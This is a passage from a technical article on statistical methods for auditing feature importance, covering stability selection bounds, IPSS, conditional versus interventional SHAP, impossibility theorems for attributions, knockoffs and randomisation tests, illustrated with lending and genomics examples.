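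Users can also aim for a given FDR. If 12 features have efp scores of 1.2 or less, the estimated FDR for those 12 is at most 1.2/12, or 10%. This approximation works best when there are many features.

The original method, by contrast, uses only the highest point of each stability path. When the base procedure is a cutoff on a score, lowering the cutoff can only let more features through, so the highest point is at the lowest cutoff and only that cutoff affects the result. IPSS gives a higher score to a feature that passes at stricter cutoffs. In a simulated lasso example with 200 features, 15 of them important, Melikechi and Miller limited the expected number of false selections to one. The original method found two important features, Shah and Samworth's r-concave version found three, and IPSS found eight and made one false selection.

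### Where the stronger bound comes from

The proof starts from Shah and Samworth's inequality, 2f_k − 1 ≤ g_k, where f_k is the selection frequency of feature k and g_k is the share of pairs in which it is selected on both halves. Cubing both sides gives (2f_k − 1)³ ≤ g_k³ whenever f_k is at least one half. Markov's inequality then limits the chance that g_k³ is large, provided that its expected value is small.

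To see why it might be small, suppose we pick a pair at random three times, with repeats allowed. Then g_k³ is the chance that the base procedure selected feature k on both halves all three times. The three picks are usually different pairs, so the feature must have been selected on six halves. If an unimportant feature has a chance of at most q/p of being selected on each half, and the selections behave as if independent, the chance of all six is at most (q/p)⁶. The picks include only two different pairs with probability about 3/B, and only one with probability 1/B². In those cases the chance is at most (q/p)⁴ and (q/p)², respectively.

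Adding this up over p features gives

expected number of false selections ≤ (1/T) × average over cutoffs of [ q²/(B²p) + 3q⁴/(Bp³) + q⁶/p⁵ ],

where T is the lowest transformed average that a kept feature can have, and q depends on the cutoff. The average of the bracket is the constant in the efp score.

The formal condition is that, for m = 1, 2 or 3 pairs, the chance of selecting an unimportant feature on both halves of every pair is at most (q/p)^(2m). The whole improvement over the older bound depends on this condition, which Melikechi and Miller concede is "unlikely to hold in general".

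If it does hold, the improvement is enormous. These are the terms for q = 10, p = 1,000 and B = 100:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| q²/p, from the original bound | 0.1 |
| q²/(B²p) | 0.00001 |
| 3q⁴/(Bp³) | 0.0000003 |
| q⁶/p⁵ | 0.000000001 |

The three IPSS terms add up to about 0.00001, nearly 10,000 times less than q²/p. Each bound then divides its figure by a factor that depends on the threshold. For a single cutoff and a selection frequency of 0.9, that factor is 0.8 in the original bound and 0.512 in the new one, so the bounds are 0.125 and about 0.00002 false selections.

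IPSS uses this slack to consider lower cutoffs, extending the range downwards until the average of the three terms reaches 0.05. With 1,000 features, the terms at a single cutoff add up to 0.05 only when q is about 170, whereas q²/p reaches 0.05 when q is about 7. Important features with weak signals often stand out only at these lower cutoffs. The theorem assumes that the range is fixed in advance, but the software finds it from the data. In the researchers' tests, changing the 0.05 limit made little difference to the results.

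### Simulations with tree-based scores

Melikechi and colleagues tested IPSS with scores from gradient boosting and random forests, two kinds of model made of decision trees. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, while random forests average many separately grown trees. Every split in a tree divides the rows into groups with more similar outcomes, and a feature's score is the total improvement from the splits that use it. Because these scores come from training, the researchers trained a new model on every half-sample, which an auditor of a deployed model would not do.

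They compared 14 methods, including these two, IPSS with the lasso, Hofner and colleagues' combination of boosting and stability selection, and five versions of knockoffs, a method that creates an artificial counterpart for each feature and compares their scores. The researchers left three methods out of most of the results because they were too slow or made too many errors.

In the first design, the 500 features followed a Gaussian distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features. Between 5 and 15 features mattered, and each of these contributed exp(−x²) to the outcome, a function that peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides. With 500 rows, a numerical outcome and a target FDR of 0.1, IPSS with boosting found 70% of the important features. IPSS with random forests found 40%, and the other methods that control false selections found almost none.

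This design is very hard for linear methods, because the best straight line through a symmetric hump is flat. Hofner and colleagues' method used the same boosting software and settings as IPSS, so this difficulty does not explain its poor result. Its actual FDR was well below the target, so its weaker bound probably made it exclude features it could safely have kept.

The second design used real RNA-sequencing data, which measure gene activity, from 569 patients with ovarian cancer. Each trial included 500 patients and 500, 2,000 or 5,000 genes. The researchers chose 10 to 30 genes to determine the outcome, sorted them into groups, and generated the outcome by applying a random nonlinear function to each group's combined activity. Correlations between some genes were as high as 0.95. IPSS with boosting kept the FDR at or below its target in every experiment. Boruta and Vita, two random-forest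 methods without a theoretical guarantee, usually had an FDR above 75%.

IPSS with the lasso did much worse than the other two versions. The true relationships were nonlinear, and its FDR exceeded the target, although all three versions rely on the same theorem. This counts against the claim that the theory carries over to any score. A user can put any score into the formula, but whether the resulting limit holds depends on the score and the data.

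The researchers also narrowed down the features before running IPSS. They computed the scores three times on the full dataset and kept only the 100 features with the highest averages. They argue that this does not affect the limit on false selections, because any false selection must come from the features that remain. But the unimportant features that remain are the ones that happen to look useful in the full dataset. Since both halves come from that dataset, these features are more likely than other unimportant ones to be selected in both. The good error rates for the tree-based versions suggest that this did little harm in these simulations.

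The researchers also tried permutation importance, which auditors can apply to a deployed model. IPSS still kept the FDR at its target but found fewer important features, perhaps because permutation importance spreads importance more evenly across features. This is the closest the study comes to the methods auditors use. The researchers did not test SHAP values and describe using them with IPSS as possible future work.

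On real data, the researchers measured how well the selected features predicted outcomes for held-out patients. For glioma, a type of brain cancer, the top 20 genes from IPSS with boosting predicted whether patients had survived to their last follow-up as well as all 10,058 genes did. Like the colon cancer test of Shah and Samworth's method, this test cannot show which selections are false.

### Estimated outcomes

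*Causal Stability Selection* (Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, 2026) extends IPSS to find which features change the effect of a treatment. Age is one such feature if a drug helps younger patients more than older ones. Here the outcome is the treatment's effect on each patient, which has to be estimated because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

In a simulation with 1,000 people and 100 features, ten of which changed the treatment effect, estimating the effects first and then running a selection method on the estimates failed for every method the researchers tried, including ordinary IPSS. The FDR exceeded its target even when they estimated each person's effect from other people's data. More than 80% of the lasso's selections were false. When the researchers gave the same methods the true effects, both the lasso and IPSS found all ten features on average,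 with very few false selections.

They solve this by moving the estimation inside the subsampling. For each half-sample, the method estimates the effects using the rows outside it, then selects features using the rows inside it. They prove a limit on the expected number of false selections for any way of estimating the effects and any base procedure, and say that the result extends to other outcomes that must be estimated from data.

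This extends the theory considerably and supports the view that stability selection is a general tool. The failure of the simpler approach also matters for audits, because a model trained once can pick up accidental patterns that recur in its outputs on every later subsample. Rerunning only the selection step does not remove them.

### Importance tests with stability selection

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, doubt that Shapley values are suitable for feature selection. In one of their examples, the first feature influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. Once the third feature is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. Yet the first two have Shapley values of 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for the third, because the calculation averages over all orders of adding the features, including those in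 which the third is added after the others. With enough data, every half-sample would give almost the same three values, so a cutoff of 0.3 would select all three features every time.

Their alternative, MinShap, replaces the average over orders with the minimum. In the example, this gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, which singles out the third feature. A supporter of using any score could reply that the theory rules out neither MinShap as the score nor a definition of importance under which all three features count.

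Zheng and Raskutti compared their method with stability selection applied to the lasso and with two importance tests. One test, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), measures how much worse a model predicts without a given feature. The other, the generalized covariance measure (GCM), predicts both the feature and the outcome from the remaining features and checks whether the two sets of errors are related. They simulated four kinds of outcome, with 3,000 rows and 20 features, eight or ten of which mattered. Stability selection used half-samples and a threshold of 0.8.

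They measured consistency over 100 simulated datasets by comparing the selected sets in pairs. For each pair, they divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one of them, so identical sets score 1.

| Outcome | LOCO | LOCO with stability selection | GCM | GCM with stability selection | MinShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
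| Nonlinear | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Logistic | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Stability selection made LOCO much more accurate, mainly because LOCO alone selected too many unimportant features. The accuracy of GCM and the lasso changed little. The FDR was low for all three. MinShap did about as well as LOCO with stability selection on three of the outcomes and better on the nonlinear one. It was also much faster in every case.

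These results support the view that stability selection can work outside linear models, since LOCO and GCM used gradient boosting for prediction. But the theorem explains very little of this success. Suppose a base procedure selected exactly the eight important features on every half of the data. With 20 features and a threshold of 0.8, the original bound would allow 8²/(0.6 × 20), or about 5.3, expected false selections among only 12 unimportant features. The low error rates must be due much more to the tests themselves and to the 3,000 rows of data.

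### Audits with few features

The same problem arises in most audits of tabular models, which have far fewer features than a study of genes. Suppose a lender's model has 20 features. The auditor selects the five with the highest scores on each half of the audit sample and keeps those with a selection frequency of at least 0.9. The original bound on the expected number of false selections is then 5²/(0.8 × 20), or about 1.56. The final list can contain at most five features, so the guarantee allows nearly a third of a full list to be false on average.

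As in Hofner and colleagues' autism data, even a threshold of 1 is not enough, because the bound for top-5 selection is still 1.25. With the top four features, about as many as a lender would normally list in a refusal letter, the bound is exactly 1 at a threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, the model would need 625 features to bring the bound for top-5 selection down to 0.05.

IPSS gives a much lower limit on expected false selections because it relies on a stronger condition on how often unimportant features are selected in both halves. For top-5 selection from 20 features with B = 100, its three terms add up to about 0.0073. Dividing by 0.512, the transformed value of a 0.9 selection frequency, gives a limit of about 0.014, roughly 100 times lower than the 1.56 for the same list of features from the same data. The IPSS simulations described above all had at least 100 features, so they did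 not test a case with only 20.

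## The view that repeated recovery shows only repeatability

Shah and Samworth's theorem is general because it does not depend on what makes a feature important. They speak informally of signal and noise, but argue that even defining the two precisely would not help explain how the method behaves. They treat the selection probability p_k as fundamental, and a feature's selection frequency is an unbiased estimate of it.

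On this view, an auditor who reruns an attribution method on 100 half-size subsamples of the audit sample learns only about repeatability, or how often the method would pick each feature on new data of that size. More reruns provide no evidence about faithfulness, which is whether the explanation correctly describes what the model does.

### What the bound leaves uncounted

The theorem's proof shows that the chance of keeping any single feature is at most p_k²/(2τ − 1), or p_k²/0.8 when the threshold τ is 0.9.

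| Selection probability p_k | Upper limit on the chance of keeping the feature |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.0125 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 |
| above 0.894 | none |

When p_k exceeds the square root of 0.8, or about 0.894, the formula gives a bound above 1, which is too large to be informative. Features in this range are likely to be kept. Markov's inequality, applied to the share of halves on which the base procedure omits a feature, shows that the chance of dropping that feature is at most (1 − p_k)/(1 − τ), which is 10% for p_k = 0.99 and τ = 0.9.

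Stability selection therefore works well for filtering out features that are selected by chance on only some halves of the data, but not for filtering out a feature that the attribution method wrongly scores high every time. Shah and Samworth do not count such a feature as an error in their theorem, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann in effect assume in their conditions that none exists.

### An unused feature near the top of the list

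A small example shows how this can happen with SHAP. Suppose the deployed model is

f = x₁ + 0.3x₃,

and the data also contain a feature x₂, which the model ignores. All three features follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.8, and x₃ is independent of both.

There are two common ways to define v(S), the average output given only the features in S. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, averages over the values the unknown features take in cases with the same known values. Interventional SHAP holds the known features fixed and draws the unknown ones from the whole dataset, ignoring any correlation between the two.

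Under the conditional version, learning x₂ first changes the estimate of the output from 0 to 0.8x₂, because x₂ helps to predict x₁. Learning x₂ after x₁ changes nothing. The score for x₂ is the average over the two orders, 0.4x₂, and the score for x₁ falls by the same amount. Under the interventional version, x₂ never changes the estimate, so its score is zero.

| Feature | In the model? | Conditional score | Mean absolute value | Interventional score | Mean absolute value |
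|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | yes | x₁ − 0.4x₂ | 0.58 | x₁ | 0.80 |
| x₂ | no | 0.4x₂ | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | yes | 0.3x₃ | 0.24 | 0.3x₃ | 0.24 |

An auditor who uses conditional SHAP and keeps the top two features will usually report x₁ and x₂. If the auditor computes the scores exactly from known correlations, x₂ wrongly outranks x₃ on about 91% of halves with 25 rows and 99.6% of halves with 100 rows, so more data makes the mistake more repeatable.

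With 100 rows in each half, x₃ has a selection probability of about 0.4%, so the chance of keeping it at a threshold of 0.9 is at most about 1 in 50,000. The guarantee applies in full here, and it excludes a feature that the model uses.

Adding 97 more unused features, all independent, makes the failure easier to see. Top-2 selection still picks x₁ and x₂ almost every time. With q = 2 and p = 100, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula gives an upper bound of 4/(0.8 × 100) = 0.05 expected false selections. If a false selection is a feature that the model does not use, the true number is about 1, which is 20 times the bound. This does not contradict the theorem, because its exchangeability assumption fails when the base procedure nearly always selects one unused feature and never selects the others.

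### The dispute over conditional and interventional SHAP

Interventional SHAP gives the right list in this example, and some researchers think it is the right version in general. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and approximated these with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the correct version and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. One can change the number entered for x₂ and leave the other inputs alone, however strongly the features are correlated in the world. If the output stays the same, x₂ did not contribute to it.

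In their own, more extreme example, a model outputs x₁, a yes-or-no feature, and x₂ always has the same value as x₁. When both are 1, the output is one half above its average, and conditional SHAP gives each feature a quarter. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing, because the rule applies to v, and under the conditional definition x₂ contributes to v even though it contributes nothing to the model.

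The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible cases. It may combine one applicant's age of 19 with another's 20 years in the same job. The training data contained nothing like this, so the model's output may be meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who favour conditional values in risk management and warn that interventional ones can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. The practical drawback of the conditional version is that someone has to model how the features depend on one another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the two versions a "catch-22".

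Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right version depends on what the user wants to know. They tested this in two settings.

For the first, they trained a model of loan default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and changed as many as ten of them to their average values, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional ranking, which sometimes selected features that had little or no effect on the model.

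Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by conditional and by interventional SHAP values. They found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so a gene can matter for the response without being in the model. They got a similar benefit by using interventional SHAP with the elastic net, a variant of the lasso that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas calculating conditional SHAP values took six hours.

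This resolution is sensible, and it gives different answers for different audits. In the US, a refusal letter that named x₂ would be inaccurate, because the lender's model does not use it. But an auditor looking for proxies may want x₂ to receive a score. If x₂ is a protected trait that the lender left out, its conditional score shows that the model's output still varies with that trait through x₁. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a clear conditional score because it is correlated with the inputs.

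*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to avoid choosing between the two kinds of value by combining them in one explanation. In the three-feature example, the combined explanation would show that x₂ has no effect in the model and gets all of its conditional score from its correlation with x₁.

Repetition cannot settle the dispute between interventional and conditional SHAP. Interventional SHAP selects x₁ and x₃ on every half of the data, and conditional SHAP selects x₁ and x₂ on nearly every half, so both pairs easily pass a selection-frequency threshold of 0.9.

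### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

Some problems remain with interventional SHAP. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, such as its average output. In this context, a method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate part for each feature, each feature's score comes from its own part alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and the paper proves that interventional SHAP does too. Conditional SHAP violates linearity when features are correlated, as x₂'s score of 0.4x₂ shows.

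The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include ones that behave one way near the case in question and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. Some of the reference data must also lie away from the case, so that the model's behaviour there can affect the average.

To see why the result holds, suppose two lenders each estimate an applicant's risk of default by adding an income term to a debt term. In both models, the income term is 12 percentage points for an applicant who earns $40,000 and averages 7 points across all applicants. The income score must then be 12 − 7 = 5 points in both, by completeness and linearity. But in one model the risk falls steadily as income rises, while in the other it is flat between $35,000 and $45,000 and falls only above that.

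The applicant asks whether earning another $1,000 would lower the estimated risk. The answer is yes for the sloping model and no for the flat one, but the two models' scores are identical. Suppose an auditor who sees only the scores answers yes with probability s. The auditor is then right about the sloping model with probability s and right about the flat one with probability 1 − s. These probabilities add up to 1 for any s, as they would for someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin.

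This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by random guessing. For any test based on the scores, they take the lowest chance of a correct yes among all models where the answer is yes, and the lowest chance of a correct no among all models where the answer is no. Their theorem shows that these two chances add up to at most 1. This limit applies to the worst case, so attributions may still do well on the models that lenders build. The theorem also concerns particular questions, such as how the model behaves near a case or what an applicant could change to get a different decision. The 5 points still correctly measure how much this income adds to the risk compared with the average.

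Recomputing the scores on fresh halves of the audit sample would give about 5 points each time for either model. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. Here the auditor would need only one query, entering an income of $41,000 to see whether the risk falls.

One could object that auditors rarely look at just one case. If they plotted the scores for many applicants against income, they would see the shape of the income part of each model, including the flat stretch. This works if the model does not change too abruptly between the incomes on the plot. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that some such assumption is necessary. In that paper, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the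 prediction being explained does not already rule out.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, interventional SHAP is uninformative by this definition. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other cases in tiny regions and give them any predictions without changing the SHAP values. Günther and colleagues extend their results to any finite number of explanations, so explaining more cases does not help by itself. If the auditor knows a limit on the tree's depth, the same scores become informative. A tree of depth ten has at most 1,024 different outputs, so it has much less capacity to isolate cases in this way. The result for unlimited depth holds even for models that add up a separate tree for each feature, where SHAP correctly reports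 each feature's contribution, so an accurate explanation of one case can reveal almost nothing about another.

### Two meanings of random guessing

Meinshausen and Bühlmann require the base procedure to do at least as well as picking features at random. On average over possible datasets, the ratio of signal to noise features among those it selects must be at least as high as among all features. Bilodeau and colleagues also use random guessing as a baseline, but they compare a test with guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question about a model, and they consider the worst case over possible models.

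A method can meet one standard and fail the other. In the lending example, suppose the data also include features that neither model uses. Interventional SHAP scores these features zero, so a suitable cutoff separates used from unused features perfectly, and the method easily meets Meinshausen and Bühlmann's condition. Its scores still cannot show whether a small raise would help the applicant.

In the three-feature example, the model is linear, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply. But conditional SHAP with top-2 selection fails Meinshausen and Bühlmann's condition. The model uses two features and ignores one, so the selected sets must contain, on average, at least twice as many used features as ignored ones, but they contain about one of each. Conditional SHAP selects the ignored feature, x₂, almost every time, compared with two-thirds of the time if two features were picked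 at random. An attribution method can thus fail even this mild condition because it measures something other than what the auditor wants to know.

### Why repeatability still matters

Defenders of repeated recovery can accept all of this and reply that repeatability is still necessary, even if it is not enough, which is correct for the list as a whole. If a procedure returns the right list with probability c, two independent runs both return it with probability c², so they must agree at least that often. An auditor who finds that the lists from two non-overlapping halves agree only 50% of the time can conclude that the procedure is right at most about 71% of the time, since 0.71² is about 0.5. Agreement gives no similar lower bound on how often the procedure is right, because two runs can agree on a wrong list.

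The argument does not carry over to single features. In the three-feature example, x₃ almost never appears on the conditional list, although the model uses it. A feature can have a low selection frequency simply because k was too small or another feature took its place.

Defenders can also reply that the attribution method is at fault and a better one would remove the bias. The three-feature example supports them, since switching to interventional SHAP corrects the list completely. But interventional SHAP can also be consistently wrong. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on both features, yet the SHAP value of one of them is zero at every point on the ring. This happens because the calculation also runs the model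 on combinations off the ring, where the researchers chose the outputs so that the effects cancel out. An auditor would wrongly discard this feature however many times the calculation was repeated.

To fix this, they shuffle each column of the audit sample separately before computing SHAP. The shuffled rows include combinations off the ring, where the feature's scores are no longer zero. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero across all combinations that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that feature over those combinations. They also prove that, for a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by less than d²ε in mean squared error.

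This second guarantee is weak for a typical audit. With 20 features, an average score of 0.001 limits the squared error to 0.4. A function that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25 for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the average score is below 0.000625. The guarantee also applies to error on the shuffled rows, many of which may describe impossible applicants.

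Other researchers change the rules that attributions must follow. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness, and builds the explanation of a model from explanations of very simple functions. A method that lacks completeness falls outside Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but it may still answer their questions incorrectly.

Which method is better also depends on what the auditor wants to know. *FADO* (2026) compared three SHAP variants on simulated data in which one feature leaked the outcome but had no causal effect on it. The variants agreed closely, and each scored the leaking feature highest among the features with no causal effect. These scores may describe the trained model faithfully if it relied on that feature, but all three variants give the wrong answer for an auditor who wants to know what causes the outcome.

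## The view that an audit should test a stated null hypothesis

Shah and Samworth thought that defining signal and noise exactly would add little to the theory of stability selection. Others start from a null hypothesis, an exact statement of what makes a feature unimportant. A test rejects this hypothesis when the data would be surprising if it were true, and the auditor chooses what rate of wrong rejections to tolerate.

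Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, give an example of why an audit should test a stated null hypothesis. A model helps to diagnose a patient, and the Shapley values are 0.35 for weight, 0.30 for age, 0.20 for height and 0.15 for blood pressure. Showing the doctor only the highest score would leave out age, which scored almost as high, while showing every positive score would include all four features. The scores provide no cutoff for which features to report, and rerunning the explainer would not provide one.

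### Three null hypotheses

Three different statements of unimportance are common:

- **Model null:** the deployed model's output does not depend on the feature.
- **Outcome null:** the real outcome is independent of the feature, given the other features.
- **Rank null:** the feature's true score is no higher than the score of the feature ranked next.

The model null can be false while the outcome null is true. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, describe a case that can be adapted to lending. Let x₁ be an applicant's debt on a standardised scale, and let x₂ be a flag that equals 1 when the debt is above average and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true log-odds of default are x₁ + x₂, and the lender's model uses this formula. For an applicant with x₁ = 0.5, the model estimates an 82% risk. Changing only the flag from 1 to 0 lowers the estimate to 62%, so the model depends on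 the flag. But the flag can be worked out from the debt, so it adds no information about default once the debt is known. An auditor should therefore list the flag when reporting what the model uses, but can leave it out when reporting what predicts default.

The reverse happens when a lender leaves a useful predictor out of the model. The model null is then true for that predictor and the outcome null is false.

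The rank null concerns only the order of the scores. If two features have equal scores, the rank null is true for both, however much the model relies on them. In the earlier example with conditional SHAP, the unused feature x₂ scored higher than the used feature x₃. The rank null is therefore false for x₂, and a good test should reject it even though the model does not use x₂.

### Knockoffs and the conditional randomisation test

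Candès and colleagues developed two methods for testing the outcome null. Both assume that the user knows how the features are distributed, but they assume nothing about how the outcome depends on the features.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that is related to the other features in the same way as the original but has no connection of its own to the outcome. The method, called model-X knockoffs, has five steps:

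1. Generate a knockoff for every feature without looking at the outcomes. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Fit a model, such as a lasso, to the outcomes, using the features and knockoffs together.
3. Subtract each knockoff's importance from its feature's importance. Call the difference W.
4. Find the smallest cutoff t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is no more than the target FDR.
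5. Keep the features with W ≥ t.

If the outcome null is true for a feature, the feature and its knockoff are indistinguishable in the data, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values can therefore be used to estimate how many unimportant features have large positive ones. Selecting features with this estimate keeps the FDR at or below the target for any sample size and any relationship between features and outcome.

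Suppose ten features have W values of 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, −2, 1.5, −1 and 0.5, and the target FDR is 20%. At a cutoff of 3, six features pass and none has W ≤ −3, so the ratio is (0 + 1)/6, or about 17%. Every lower cutoff gives a ratio above 20%, so the method keeps those six.

With a target of 10%, the method would keep no features. The ratio is at least 1 divided by the number of features kept, so at that target the method keeps either at least ten features or none. A lender who wants four reasons for a refusal letter would have to accept a target of at least 25%. Candès and colleagues describe a version without the added 1, which can return shorter lists but controls only a modified FDR.

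The conditional randomisation test handles one feature at a time. The user computes an importance score for the feature, replaces its whole column with random draws from its distribution given the other features, and recomputes the score. After K replacements, the p-value is

(1 + number of replacement scores at least as high as the original) / (K + 1).

If the outcome null is true, the original column is another draw from the same distribution, so the p-value is 5% or lower at most 5% of the time. In a simulation with 400 rows and 600 features, this test found more of the important features than knockoffs did. It took about three years of computing time, compared with six hours for knockoffs.

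The p-values that standard software prints for a logistic regression are a poor substitute. Candès and colleagues simulated datasets with 500 rows and 200 features. A feature that had no effect got a p-value of 5% or lower in 17% to 19% of the datasets.

Both methods test how the features relate to the real outcome, and neither examines a deployed model directly. The knockoff method trains a new model because the deployed one has no inputs for knockoffs.

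### Tests for a fixed model

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, explain that putting the model's output in place of the real outcome fails for a model such as a neural network. Almost any change to an input changes the output at least slightly, so the null hypothesis is false for every feature, and a sufficiently powerful test would select them all.

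Their replacement null concerns one case at a time. It holds that the model's output is no more extreme than one would expect if the feature's value were a random draw from some uninformative distribution, usually one that depends on the other features. The Interpretability Randomization Test works as follows:

1. Run the model on the case and record the output.
2. Redraw the feature's value, keep the other features fixed, and run the model again.
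3. Repeat the second step K times.
4. Compute the p-value as in the conditional randomisation test, by counting how many of the new outputs are at least as high as the original.
5. Do the same for every other feature, then correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a p-value cutoff that depends on the target FDR.

The correction requires many draws. With 20 features and a target FDR of 5%, a feature selected alone needs a p-value of 0.25% or less, which takes at least 399 draws.

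The test easily excludes a feature that the model does not use, because redrawing it never changes the output and the p-value is always 1. But the test can also exclude a feature that the model relies on heavily. In the lending example at the start, an applicant with a missed payment and high debt had an estimated risk of 32%, and the missed payment had the higher SHAP score. Half of the applicants in that example had missed a payment, so redrawing this feature gives 32% again about half the time, and the p-value is about 0.5. If only 1% of comparable applicants had missed a payment, the p-value would be about 0.01, even though the model would treat this applicant in exactly the same way. The test therefore measures how unusual the feature's effect is rather than how much the model uses the feature.

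Burns and colleagues' simulations reflect this definition. They trained a neural network whose output depended on all 25 of its features, but counted a feature as important only when its value came from an unusual distribution, which happened 30% of the time. With correlated features and a target FDR of 20%, the actual FDR was 13%, and the test found 72% of the important features. In a second model, which responded only when both features in a pair passed a threshold, the test found no important features when the features were correlated.

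The results also depend on whether the redrawn values are realistic. For image classifiers, Burns and colleagues used a faster test that needs only one draw per feature, and they filled in the tested patch with an image-generation model. In a photograph of an airship, the test selected an arbitrary patch of sky. The generated replacement looked unrealistic and lowered the probability of "airship" from 97% to 81%. Users can at least see what went wrong by looking at the replacement.

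*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different null for studies of a network's internal workings, which is randomised computation, such as a network with random weights. It applies this to probing, where researchers train a simple model to read some property from a network's internal activity. The test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects. A finding that also appears in a random network is weak evidence about what the trained network learned, even if it appears in every rerun.

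### Shapley values as test results

Teneggi and colleagues connect Shapley values to tests of this kind. A feature's Shapley value averages over sets of other features, and their method, SHAP-XRT, tests for each set whether adding the feature changes the distribution of the output.

To run one of these tests, the auditor fixes the features in the set and the feature of interest at their actual values, draws the remaining features from their conditional distribution, and records the output. The auditor then generates K comparison outputs, this time drawing the feature of interest at random too. The p-value comes from the same formula as before. If the set contains all the other features, this is Burns and colleagues' test.

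Teneggi and colleagues prove that, for a model with outputs between 0 and 1, a feature's average contribution to a set, γ, limits the expected p-value of the corresponding test. When K is large,

expected p-value ≤ 1 − γ.

Only a contribution of at least 0.95 guarantees an expected p-value of 5% or less, and a contribution that large would move the output almost from one end of its range to the other. A contribution below about −0.22 guarantees an expected p-value above 5%, because the test detects only increases. Between these values, the contribution doesn't determine whether the expected p-value is above 5%.

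A similar result holds for the whole Shapley value, φ. The null hypothesis is that the feature makes no difference to any set, and the expected p-value is at most 2(1 − φ). The missed payment in the lending example has a Shapley value of 10 percentage points, or 0.10, so the limit is 1.8. This limit is uninformative because a p-value cannot exceed 1. The same is true for any Shapley value of 0.5 or less, which probably covers most scores an auditor will see.

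If the auditor ignores these limits and runs the tests directly, the p-values depend on a choice that has nothing to do with the model, which is whether to compare single outputs or averages of L outputs. In the missed payment example, with no other features fixed, comparing single outputs gives an expected p-value of about 0.38. Comparing averages over very many outputs amounts to comparing 22% with 14%, and the p-value falls to its minimum of 1/(K + 1), or 0.01 for 99 comparisons. It would fall to the same minimum if the averages were 14.1% and 14%. An auditor can query a deployed model as often as computing time allows, and with enough queries any positive contribution becomes statistically significant, so a small p-value is not evidence that a feature matters much.

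The combined null also has the same problem as conditional SHAP. In the three-feature example, the model ignores x₂, but learning x₂ still changes the expected output. The combined null is therefore false for the empty set, and x₂ counts as important. That result is correct under the combined null, but it would mislead an auditor who cares about the model null.

### Certifying the top ranks

Goldwasser and Hooker test the rank null. They assume that each score is an unbiased estimate with independent, normally distributed error of known variance. In practice, they estimate the variance from the explainer's random draws.

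Their first procedure finds how many of the top ranks are reliable. It tests whether the highest-ranked feature truly has a higher score than every feature below it. If the feature passes, the procedure repeats the test for the next one down, stopping at the first failure. The tests account for the fact that noise probably helped the top-ranked feature reach its position. If the procedure certifies K ranks, the probability that all of them are correct is at least 1 − α.

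Typically, the closest competitor is the next feature down, so with α = 5%, the gap between the two scores must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. Suppose the top three scores are 10, 8 and 7.5 points, each with a standard error of 0.5. Each gap then has a standard error of 0.71. The first gap is 2.8 times its standard error, so the procedure certifies the top feature. The second is only 0.7 times its standard error, so the procedure stops there.

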